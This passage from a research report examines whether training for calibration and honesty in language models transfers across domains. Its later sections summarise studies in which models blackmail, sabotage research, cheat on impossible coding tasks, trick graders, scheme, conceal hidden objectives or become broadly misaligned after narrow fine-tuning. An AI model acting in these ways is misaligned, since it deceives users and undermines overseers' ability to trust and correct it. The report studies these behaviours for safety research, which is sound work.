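| 30B model, TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 30B model, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 7B model, GPQA | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 7B model, TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 7B model, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The models did better than this estimate in all six cases, so more than ranking carried over. They also lowered their confidence on the harder question sets as a whole, though not by enough.

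A rival method in the same study had no such ability. It asks for a single confidence before the model reasons, and in the larger model it gave nearly the same confidence for every problem (its AUROC on mathematics was 0.508). Its ECE on mathematics was only 0.023 because that confidence was close to its accuracy of 83 per cent. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, its accuracy was 21, 21 and 78 points lower, and its ECE rose to 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76. A developer who looked only at ECE on mathematics would have rated it about equal to CALIBER.

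Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first confidence estimate teaches the model to use cues in the question itself, such as its subject, format or difficulty. They tested this indirectly by swapping the two targets. For the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028) but worse on the other three sets, including SimpleQA (0.53 against 0.30). This is decent evidence that the choice of target matters for transfer, but it doesn't establish which cues the model uses.

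In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a small separate network, the companion, to estimate confidence instead of having the model do it. While Qwen3-8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, they saved its activations for each attempt and recorded whether the attempt was right. They then trained the companion to predict success from the activations. They tested it on five sets of factual questions, where Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 31 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on mathematics.

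| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |
| Companion, best variant for each measure | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |

The companion's calibration barely changed while its ranking became much worse, which is the reverse of what the opening example would predict. Part of the explanation may be how the researchers trained the variant with an ECE of 0.104. Its training target is 0 for a wrong attempt and, for a right one, the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. If a problem has a success rate of 50 per cent, the average target is only 25 per cent. This teaches the companion to be too cautious, which happens to help calibration when accuracy falls. On WebQuestions, where the model did best, the companion's average confidence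 was 44 per cent and the model was right 57 per cent of the time.

A second explanation is that the companion learned from attempts made throughout the model's training, including many early failures. The same network trained only on the finished model's attempts had an ECE of 0.176 on facts. Ni and colleagues favour this explanation, but both explanations could be true.

Ranking factual answers by agreement among ten sampled answers worked slightly better than using the companion, and it required no confidence training. Anyone who only needs to know which answers to check first might prefer this method, though it takes about nine times as long as generating a single answer.

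The RLCR results on individual fact sets hint at what carries over from mathematics. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in a chain, the model was right 13 per cent of the time and its confidence averaged 32 per cent. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, often about obscure people and things, it was right 22 per cent of the time and its confidence averaged 70 per cent. The model probably learned from mathematics that problems with many steps are risky, and a short question about an unknown screenwriter doesn't look risky in that way.

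### A probe that failed between domains

In the cases so far, lower accuracy was at least part of the problem. Kale largely ruled this out by choosing questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 per cent of any dataset. The questions covered factual recall, logic and mathematics. He trained linear probes on five open models to predict, before a model answered, whether it would be right. In a second version, he trained the predictor to match a better probe that had access to activations after the answer.

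The table gives the average ECE after training on 500 examples.

| | Same dataset | Another dataset in the same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Trained to match the later probe | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

More examples did not improve calibration between domains. With 25 to 500 examples, the ECE stayed between 0.55 and 0.63 for both versions. On data this balanced, a constant confidence of 50 per cent would have an ECE of at most 0.15, far better than the probes. A change in accuracy can't explain this. The probes must have based extreme predictions on something in the activations whose relationship with success differs between domains.

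Kale concludes that there does not appear to be a universal representation of confidence across these domains. Extending that conclusion to activations in general looks premature, since the companion also moved from mathematics to facts and kept an ECE of about 0.1. However, the companion used activations from the complete answer and had vastly more training examples, while Kale's predictor used only the question. A probe with the wrong scale may also still rank answers fairly well, but Kale gives only the ECE for this test.

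### Moving a correction to easier or harder questions

Ma and colleagues also fitted corrections on one arithmetic set and used them unchanged on another. Here the raw score was the average probability of the words in the final answer, which was almost always close to 1. The table gives the ECE with isotonic regression.

| Model and test set | Accuracy | No correction | Correction from the same set | Correction from the other set |
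|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 |

A correction from the easy set improved calibration on the hard set, but a correction from the hard set made calibration worse on the easy set. Even the improvement was modest. For Llama on GSMHard, the correction from the easy set gave an expected calibration error of 0.413, while stating 50 per cent confidence every time would give 0.15.

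The difference in accuracy between the two sets explains most of this. If a correction replaced every score with the accuracy of the set it came from, its ECE on the other set would equal that difference, which is 0.47 for Llama and 0.24 for Qwen. These values roughly match the last column. The correction from the easy set lowers confidence a little, which helps somewhat on harder questions, but the one from the hard set lowers it far too much for easy questions.

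Temperature scaling was less harmful in one case, where Qwen's correction from the hard set slightly improved its calibration on the easy one. But moving a temperature between models could make calibration much worse. With Qwen's temperature, Llama had an ECE of 0.824 on GSM8K. This exactly matches its accuracy there, as it would if Llama had zero confidence in every answer. The same kind of swap improved ECE on GSMHard, but only because most answers there are wrong, so near-zero confidence is closer to the actual accuracy.

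Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, got much better results across datasets that seem to differ more. They fitted Platt scaling on one of three datasets, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) or TruthfulQA. A language model then rewrote each answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and three other models rated how confident the new wording sounded.

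Every correction taken from another dataset reduced a version of expected calibration error (ECE), by between 12 and 62 per cent on average across five models. Some reduced the error more than the test dataset's own correction did. When confidence was based on agreement among 20 answers, a correction from TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62 per cent, while MMLU's own correction reduced it by 50 per cent.

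Yeh and colleagues explain these cases by a shared direction of error. If a model is overconfident on two datasets, a strong correction fitted on the first can help on the second more than a weak correction fitted on the second itself. But the size of the error must be similar too, since Llama was overconfident on both arithmetic sets and the correction from the hard one still overshot on the other. The rewriting itself also affects the results, because almost any added hedge would help a model that states everything as fact, whichever dataset the correction came from.

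### Thresholds with a guarantee

Many users need a rule for when to accept an answer rather than a percentage, with some assurance about how often accepted answers will be wrong. Conformal risk control provides such a rule. Developers mark a sample of answers right or wrong, then choose the lowest confidence threshold at which they can be statistically sure that the error rate among accepted answers is below a limit, such as 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of that limit, they need at least 29 accepted answers in the sample, even if all are correct, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

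The guarantee assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not apply in a new domain, even if the model's ranking is intact. In the opening example, accepting only answers with 90 per cent confidence gives an error rate of 10 per cent in the source domain and 38 per cent in the target domain.

Calibration can fail even when the subject stays the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested the standard method on school science questions with a limit of 10 per cent. When they only split the questions at random, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11 per cent of trials, more than the intended 5 per cent. When they moderately changed the mix of question groups, the standard method exceeded it in up to 47 per cent of trials.

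Their remedy sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions and combines them with an overall one. On randomly split science questions, Qwen3-4B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but it answered only 48 per cent of questions instead of 85. Each group needs at least 30 marked examples, and questions from smaller groups use the broader threshold, so the remedy doesn't help with a subject that has no marked examples. Even with marked examples, there may be no threshold that is good enough. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set, Qwen3-4B declined every question.

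### What was moved, and how far

We might expect a ranking signal to transfer best, a correction less well and a threshold worst, and all three to transfer less well as the domains become less similar. The table sorts the results so that readers can check this.

| What was moved | Change of domain | At home | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, CALIBER 30B | Mathematics to TriviaQA, GPQA, SimpleQA | AUROC 0.80 | 0.86, 0.73, 0.67 |
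| Ranking, companion | Mathematics to facts | AUROC 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence, CALIBER 30B | Mathematics to TriviaQA, GPQA, SimpleQA | ECE 0.02 | 0.11, 0.03, 0.40 |
| Predictor before the answer, Kale | Another dataset, another domain | ECE 0.19 | 0.27, 0.56 |
| Correction, Llama | Easy to hard arithmetic | ECE 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Correction, Llama | Hard to easy arithmetic | ECE 0.06 | 0.36 |
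| Correction, Yeh and colleagues | Between three question sets | – | Error falls by 12–62% |
| Threshold, Salem and colleagues | Different mix of question groups | Over the limit in 11% of trials | Up to 47% |

The expectation about ranking holds up reasonably well. Ranking stayed above chance in every row where it was measured, but it usually weakened, so the opening example's assumption that the signal behaves the same everywhere is too optimistic.

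Kale's predictors got steadily worse as the test data became less like the training data. For corrections, though, distance in subject or format seems a poor guide. Corrections transferred poorly between the two arithmetic sets, which are very similar, but helped across exam questions, reading comprehension and popular misconceptions. Their success depended on whether the model was wrong by a similar amount on both datasets. Thresholds failed even when the subject stayed the same.

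This suggests measuring accuracy in the new domain first. If the signal still behaves as it did in the original domain, that accuracy figure is enough to correct the confidence in the opening example. Marking 100 answers from the new domain would estimate the 30 per cent accuracy to within about 9 points either way. Shifting all the odds to match would cut the ECE from 0.32 to about 0.07, even if the estimate were off by the full 9 points. If the signal has changed, developers need to fit a new curve. Ma and colleagues found that just 50 marked answers brought a large improvement.

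Neither repair improves the ranking. On SimpleQA, where CALIBER's larger model had an AUROC of 0.67 and was right 5 per cent of the time, a perfect correction would lower almost every percentage to near 5. The user would know to distrust the model on such questions, but would still have only a weak indication of which few answers were right.

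## Training honesty or dishonesty narrowly and testing broadly

The factuality and calibration experiments trained one skill and tested it on other subjects. If honesty is a general disposition, training should also carry over from one kind of behaviour to another. For example, a model that learns to retract a false medical claim should become less likely to cheat on a programming task or hide its instructions from a user.

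### Replacing 5 per cent of the training data

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI built a training set around fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. A language model wrote the conversations, each of which combines a trait with one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation comes with a list of what a good answer should do. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the model cited earlier is real. A good answer retracts the claim and doesn't invent a new citation.

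The researchers then ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, with the same amount of computing. The baseline run used only OpenAI's standard training data. In the other run, the trait conversations replaced 5 per cent of that data. The researchers compared the two models on 53 tests of deception, safety, health advice and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 points.

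Further runs changed what went into the 5 per cent. The table counts only differences that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Tests | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | 53 from outside the training set | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | 19 outside health | 14 | 1 |
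| All twelve domains | General helpfulness | 10 of the outside tests | 0 | 0 |

The health-only run raised the model's scores on 17 of the 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible programming tasks, which can lead a model to cheat, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On a test of deception in the model's written reasoning, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.66. A run that left out both health and science still improved the model's health answers.

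The last row shows that the conversations alone had no measurable effect. Rewarding the trait significantly improved scores on seven of the ten tests, but rewarding helpfulness and following instructions instead did not significantly improve any of them.

These results are hard to explain if the model learned only habits specific to medicine. But although the health-only run was limited to one subject, its reward covered beneficial conduct in general. The run therefore can't show that training honesty alone improves a model's other behaviour, or that training other good behaviour makes a model honest. To test this, researchers would need to reward truthfulness alone and test the other traits, then reward the other traits and test truthfulness.

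### What else could have raised the scores

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9 per cent versus 13.2 per cent on the alignment tests and 2.7 per cent versus 1.5 per cent in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions that neither refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

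That average overstates how far the training carries over, because seven of the twenty tests measure the traits the model was trained on. The average gain is 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other thirteen. There is often no gain on the tests closest to honesty.

| Test, refusals removed | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 0.61 | 0.61 |
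| Deception in tasks with images | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Scheming | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The extra refusals may be a real improvement, since refusing to take part in a deception can be honest, but refusing is different from answering truthfully. The trait-trained model also did better on MASK, but MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies, and the refusal analysis leaves it out.

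The results also depend on the scoring method. In a separate set of tests, meant to check whether a monitor could still catch misbehaviour, scheming fell from 68 to 39 per cent of cases, while cheating on impossible programming tasks hardly changed (50 to 47 per cent). The table shows the reverse pattern, so none of these tests is strong evidence on its own.

If language models graded both the training answers and the tests, some of the gains could come from graders giving higher scores to a careful style with many stated limits. The helpfulness run doesn't rule this out, because rewarding helpfulness wouldn't teach that style. But this explanation is less likely because the tests came from many independent researchers with different grading procedures, and some of the health tests use criteria that physicians wrote.

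The trait-trained model also became more capable. It solved 30.5 per cent of realistic software problems, compared with 23.4 per cent for the baseline, and scored about 5 points higher on graduate-level science. Training on conversations about fairness or medication would not obviously improve programming. Whatever caused these gains may also have raised the model's scores on tests that depend on knowledge, such as the medical ones.

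Lastly, the model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with users, and the trait-trained model improved on 14 of them. But the average gain across those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. Perhaps ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement, or part of the effect is confined to situations that look like tests.

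The study is good evidence that rewarding good conduct in one subject changes conduct in others, but the evidence is much weaker for honesty.

### Training models to admit false answers

A narrower approach trains only what a model reports about itself. *Spilling the Beans* introduced a method in which each training example has two exchanges. The model first answers a factual question, and half the time the answer is false. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model confesses if it wasn't. Models trained this way later admitted hidden objectives when researchers questioned them about quite different tasks.

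The drawback is that the training also teaches the model to give false answers. In 2026 Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by having a model confess to mistakes it already made. They asked GPT-4.1 each question from a large exam set ten times and kept those it answered correctly 40 to 80 per cent of the time. From these questions they built two training sets, one in which the false answer was an option the model never chose and one in which it was the model's own mistake.

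They tested the trained models in two unfamiliar settings. In the first, they inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score is the share of wrong answers the model admitted were wrong, minus the share of right answers it said were wrong. In the second, the model worked as a tutor with a secret instruction, such as to get the user's email address, and the researchers later asked it about hidden goals.

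| | Untrained | Supplied errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession score under orders to conceal | About 5 | 48 | 5 |
| Admitting a hidden objective when asked | – | Close to the maximum | Much lower |
| Errors on facts the untrained model had got right | 9% | 48% | 11% |

The version that carried over also greatly damaged the model's answers, while the less harmful one barely carried over. (The original recipe also caused errors on 43 per cent of these facts. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as essentially zero in its introduction but as 9 per cent in its results.) In this report's terms, training on supplied errors made the model more honest about itself but less truthful about everything else. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that developers could use this training to interrogate a model, but not to train one they plan to release.

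They tested two explanations for the difference and found support for neither. One was that the model may have believed its own mistakes, so confessing to them taught it nothing about admitting known falsehoods. To test this, they compared training on mistakes the model made occasionally (13 per cent of the time on average) with training on mistakes it made often (65 per cent), using equally difficult questions. Both versions did about equally badly on hidden objectives.

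Both trained models rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89 per cent of the time. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model had learned to disown whatever it had just said, because such a model should reject its own wrong answers but not other people's. The model trained on its own errors did disown its own wrong answers more often than the other model did (47 per cent of the time against 27), but it was the one whose honesty failed to carry over.

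The researchers guess that a tendency to report in line with what the model believes carries over. Alternatively, the amount of change to the model could explain both the wider transfer and the damage to its factual accuracy. Imitating its own mistakes alters a model little because it already produces them, while imitating answers it never gives alters it a lot. It is also doubtful that the second training set concerned honesty at all, since admitting a good-faith mistake is closer to correcting an error than to confessing a lie. The evidence is limited because it all comes from one closed model and largely from one training run per version.

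### When there was no lie to correct

In the original method, training on confessions alone, without the false first answers, had almost no effect, possibly because there was no dishonesty for it to remove. The untrained model already admitted its false answers when nobody was pressing it to conceal anything.

It is useful in any study of this kind to check whether the model already gives the answers it is being trained to give. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, more examples of it saying so won't make it honest elsewhere. A team at Anthropic did get wider effects by training models to report honestly on answers they had written themselves. Average honesty rose from 27 to 52 per cent across five unfamiliar settings, in three of which the models had earlier been trained to lie about something unrelated.

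OpenAI's work on confessions is harder to interpret. After the main answer, a system message asks the model to report any way it fell short of its instructions. A language model scores the report for accuracy, and this reward is separate from the main answer's, so the model being trained gains nothing by using the report to make the main answer look better. The researchers then tested whether the model confessed to particular kinds of misconduct, such as deliberately answering badly. Confession rates rose somewhat from an already high level.

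However, when the researchers examined failed confessions, they found no case where the model had left something out on purpose, either before or after the training. The failures came from confusion or ambiguity, so the training may have made the model more thorough rather than more honest. One experiment suggests a gain in honesty. A model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words its lines contained, and its confession rate approached 100 per cent while the trick spread. But nobody ran the same experiment without confession training, so it isn't clear that the training caused the model to confess.

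A better test would start with a situation where the untrained model lies in its confession. Otherwise, honesty is only one of several possible explanations for a rise in the confession rate.

### The same conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, compared training a model on examples of good behaviour that include the reasons for it with training on examples that leave the reasons out. The tests put the model in charge of a task, with tools such as email, and gave it an opportunity to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity in 22 per cent of cases.

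The researchers wrote thousands of very similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which it turned down every temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. They then had Claude write new responses under an extra instruction to consider its ethical obligations and be open about them, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses the model again turned down every temptation, but it also explained why. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

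This comparison does not quite isolate the effect of giving reasons, since the extra instruction could have improved the responses in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from a training set less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it matched the best result from the near-identical scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broad audit of misbehaviour. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19 per cent, so the quality of the advice matters too.

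Anthropic had already learned that a test can be misleading when it closely resembles the training. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios nearly identical to the test's, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model before fine-tuning on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec and the thinking behind it. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave.

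In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

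As with the truth rule and the assessor rule, the cheese examples fit two rules equally well. What the model had learned beforehand determined which rule it took from them, so changing that earlier learning can change the outcome. Li and colleagues then applied the method to misconduct by AI agents, using fine-tuning data that contained only short conversations.

| Misconduct rate | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
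|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With enough fine-tuning data, written-out reasoning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B. The content of the documents also mattered. Li and colleagues expanded a spec of five rules either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding many detailed subrules. Both versions lowered misconduct, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this fell from 20 per cent of cases to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with subrules.

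These figures all measure general misconduct. Blackmail and leaking company data are wrong whether or not the model lies about them, so misconduct could fall from 22 to 3 per cent without any change in the model's honesty. But the same design would work well for studying honesty. Researchers could train two models on the same biographies, with the same admissions of ignorance. Beforehand, one model would train on text about how people rely on what it tells them, and the other on text about how reviewers penalise unsupported claims. Researchers could then ask both models about the painkiller recall in a setting where no reviewer would see the answers.

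### Bad training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its responses in unrelated conversations expressed a wish to harm or rule over people. This effect, called emergent misalignment, prompted Jagadeesh and colleagues to look for the reverse.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the bad content from the effect of training on code. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with higher scores being better.

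| Test | No code training | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Broad alignment | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Training GPT-4o on insecure code lowered its score by 12 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. It scored 19.5 points below a copy trained on secure code, because the secure code raised that copy's score for unclear reasons. The lower score doesn't prove that the model lied, since it may have forgotten some facts. But its score on the deception test also fell, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The model still refused almost all harmful requests.

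The open models were less susceptible. Only two of the twelve, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. Across about two dozen runs in total, 13 made the model less truthful and 7 made it misaligned, but only 5 did both. If the two problems were unrelated, roughly four runs would have done both by chance.

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the twelve models to give reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned on the broad test, which is less surprising given that many of its questions concern safety and harm. Seven also became less truthful on TruthfulQA. The other five stayed about as truthful as before, even though they had learned to say false and dangerous things about medicine. In ten of the twelve models, truthfulness either fell after both the code and the medical training or fell after neither, so something about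 the model itself may determine how far the effects of narrow training spread. With so few models, this pattern could also be due to chance.

On average, models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before they became misaligned. In 11 of the 13 runs where truthfulness fell, the researchers could have stopped training early enough to prevent it. In the other two, it fell when the model had learned little or none of the task, so stopping early could not have helped.

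Training good traits into a model first may limit this kind of spread. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, its score on one health test fell by 0.31, nearly as much as an ordinary model's, which fell by 0.35. On general alignment questions, its score fell by only 0.07, while the ordinary model's fell by 0.46. But the ordinary model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, so the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

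### What ordinary training does to truthfulness

Training on morally neutral tasks can affect honesty. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and programming and measured fifteen other aspects of their behaviour. Some models learned by imitating reference solutions, and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts.

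Imitation changed the scores by 5.0 points on average, and reinforcement learning changed them by 1.5. Factuality was among the areas that imitation changed most. Of 60 measurements after imitation, 28 improved and 30 got worse. Reinforcement learning still made one Llama model hallucinate noticeably more. A strong penalty for departing from the original model's outputs halved the changes from imitation, but it cancelled improvements as well as losses. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

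Training on a professional subject has similarly mixed effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found that Gemma-2 2B dropped from 53 to 46 per cent on TruthfulQA after training on health questions, while Llama 3.2 1B rose from 43 to 46 per cent after training on legal ones. (The paper calls this score "factual calibration", but it measures accuracy and has nothing to do with stated confidence.)

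In several of these experiments, text from outside the model seems to change it more than its own text does. Reference solutions disturbed factuality more than the models' own attempts did, supplied errors changed GPT-4.1 more than its own errors did, and biographies worked better as training material when the model had written them itself. The model's own output therefore looks like the safer source for a developer who wants a narrow improvement with few side effects, but it may be the wrong choice for one who wants the training to spread.

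These results also help in interpreting emergent misalignment, because some loss of truthfulness after fine-tuning is ordinary drift. Comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code accounts for this drift, so it is stronger evidence than comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning.

### Whether training selects a character

Marks and colleagues theorize that each training example works as evidence about the assistant's character, which fits much of what these experiments found. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, and might well deceive people in other ways. Retracting an invented medical trial suggests a conscientious person, who would be less likely to cheat on a programming task. If the model had learned only habits, it would be odd for training on health conversations to affect its programming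 at all.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour. The behaviour then spreads less to other tasks. In one case that Schreiber and Goldstein describe, this cut misalignment in a small GPT model from about 20 to 3 per cent. The model produces the same bad outputs either way, but doing something harmful on request reveals less about a person's character than doing it unasked. Targeted prompts can still bring much of the behaviour back. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite earlier OpenAI work that found directions in a model's activations corresponding to toxic characters. Steering a model along them made it misbehave on many kinds of task.

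The trait-trained model was also less affected by prompts to play a bad role. When a prompt told it to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on health tests fell by 0.12, while the baseline's fell by 0.25. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both models equally, so the training hadn't made the model unresponsive to role prompts in general.

The theory has more trouble explaining why some traits did not change together. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o was less truthful but refused harmful requests as firmly as before. In the open models, truthfulness and broader alignment worsened together barely more often than chance would predict. One could reasonably reply that the characters are more specific than "good" and "bad", and that a reckless doctor may be truthful about history. But the theory then predicts very little until somebody works out which traits belong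 together, perhaps from how they vary across models.

Its explanation of the confession experiments is better, though it comes after the fact. A model trained on supplied errors learns to play someone who lies half the time and admits it when asked. Such a person would reveal a hidden objective and also answer easy questions wrongly, as GPT-4.1 did. Admitting an innocent mistake reveals much less about a person, which would explain why training on the model's own errors changed little else.

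The same reasoning applies when a model behaves well without explaining why. A model that silently passes up a chance to blackmail someone could be principled, afraid of getting caught, or unaware that it had the chance. Once it gives its reasons, most of those explanations no longer fit.

The timing of emergent misalignment suggests a mixture of the two views. If a bad character were the easiest way to fit the examples, it should appear early in training. But in most runs the model first learned to write insecure code and became misaligned only with further training. It seems to have learned a habit first, and its character may have changed later.

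Even a thoroughly honest character helps only while the model is playing it. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's safety training failed to carry over when the model worked as an agent largely because nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's principles, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" If a company gives a model a new name and new loyalties so it can act as spokesperson for a painkiller, the model may stop playing the honest character.

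## Correlations across situations in people and in models

Researchers can also look for a general disposition toward honesty without training anything. They measure honesty in many situations and check whether the people or models that are more honest than others in one situation are also more honest in the rest. Psychologists were doing this with people long before language models existed.

The correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, depends on how individuals compare with one another and not on how honest they are overall. Suppose three people lie in 5, 10 and 15 per cent of their ordinary conversations, and in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of their sales pitches. The correlation is 1, although all three are far less honest when selling. A high correlation between situations with different incentives therefore doesn't mean that people are equally honest in both.

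### Honesty tests for schoolchildren

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with an answer key for the children to mark themselves. Comparing the papers with the copies showed whether the children had changed any answers. In another test, the children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very good score meant they had peeked. Other tests involved coins they could steal, athletic results they reported themselves, and questions about whether they had cheated.

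*Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, reports a correlation of only about 0.20 between a child's honesty in any two situations. At that correlation, if half the children cheat on each of two tests, 60 per cent of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40 per cent of those who are honest on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of specific habits, each tied to the situations in which a child learned it.

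In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data using the more reliable tests and found a general component that accounted for more than a third of the variation in scores. Burton thought that children did differ in a general tendency to resist temptation, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that children could not be sorted into honest and dishonest groups.

### What adding up tests can recover

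A single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. One child may be honest because the teacher is standing nearby, and another may cheat because the subject worries him. If these influences are unrelated from one test to the next, they partly cancel out when the scores are added together, while any influence the tests share adds up.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. Take k tests with the same spread of scores and an average correlation of r. In units of one test's variance, their total has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. The covariance between this total and the total of k other tests of the same kind is k²r. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the correlation between the two totals, which is the reliability of either one:

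reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten tests and an average correlation of 0.2, the reliability of the combined score is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Weak correlations between pairs of tests are therefore compatible with a general factor that a larger set of tests would measure quite well.

By the same reasoning, the correlation between the total score on k tests and the score on one new test is kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r). The table uses r = 0.2 throughout.

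| Tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The last column never goes above √0.2, or about 0.45. Adding up the results of many tests makes it possible to predict how honest someone will be on average, but helps much less in predicting what they will do in one particular situation. The middle column is reassuring for a developer who wants to know how often a model misleads people across all its uses, but the last column is more relevant to one who is about to put the model in charge of a drug company's customer service.

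A reliable total also doesn't prove that a single factor exists. Suppose there are 100 unrelated habits, and each test draws on 20 of them at random. Two tests then share four habits on average, which gives a correlation of 4/20, or 0.2. Two totals of ten tests each would correlate at about 0.71, as before, even though the example includes no general trait of honesty. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to a general factor of intelligence in 1916.

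### Whether people who cheat once cheat again

*Moral Character* describes a study by Meindl and colleagues that found something close to the pattern in the table. College students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness several times a day for nine days. Reports from two moments on the same day correlated at 0.35 to 0.74, and averages for the two halves of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. Part of this consistency could come from a stable self-image, since students who think of themselves as honest may report honest conduct whatever they did. A similar study, in which coders rated recorded snippets of speech, also found consistency, but in behaviours such as gratitude and condescension.

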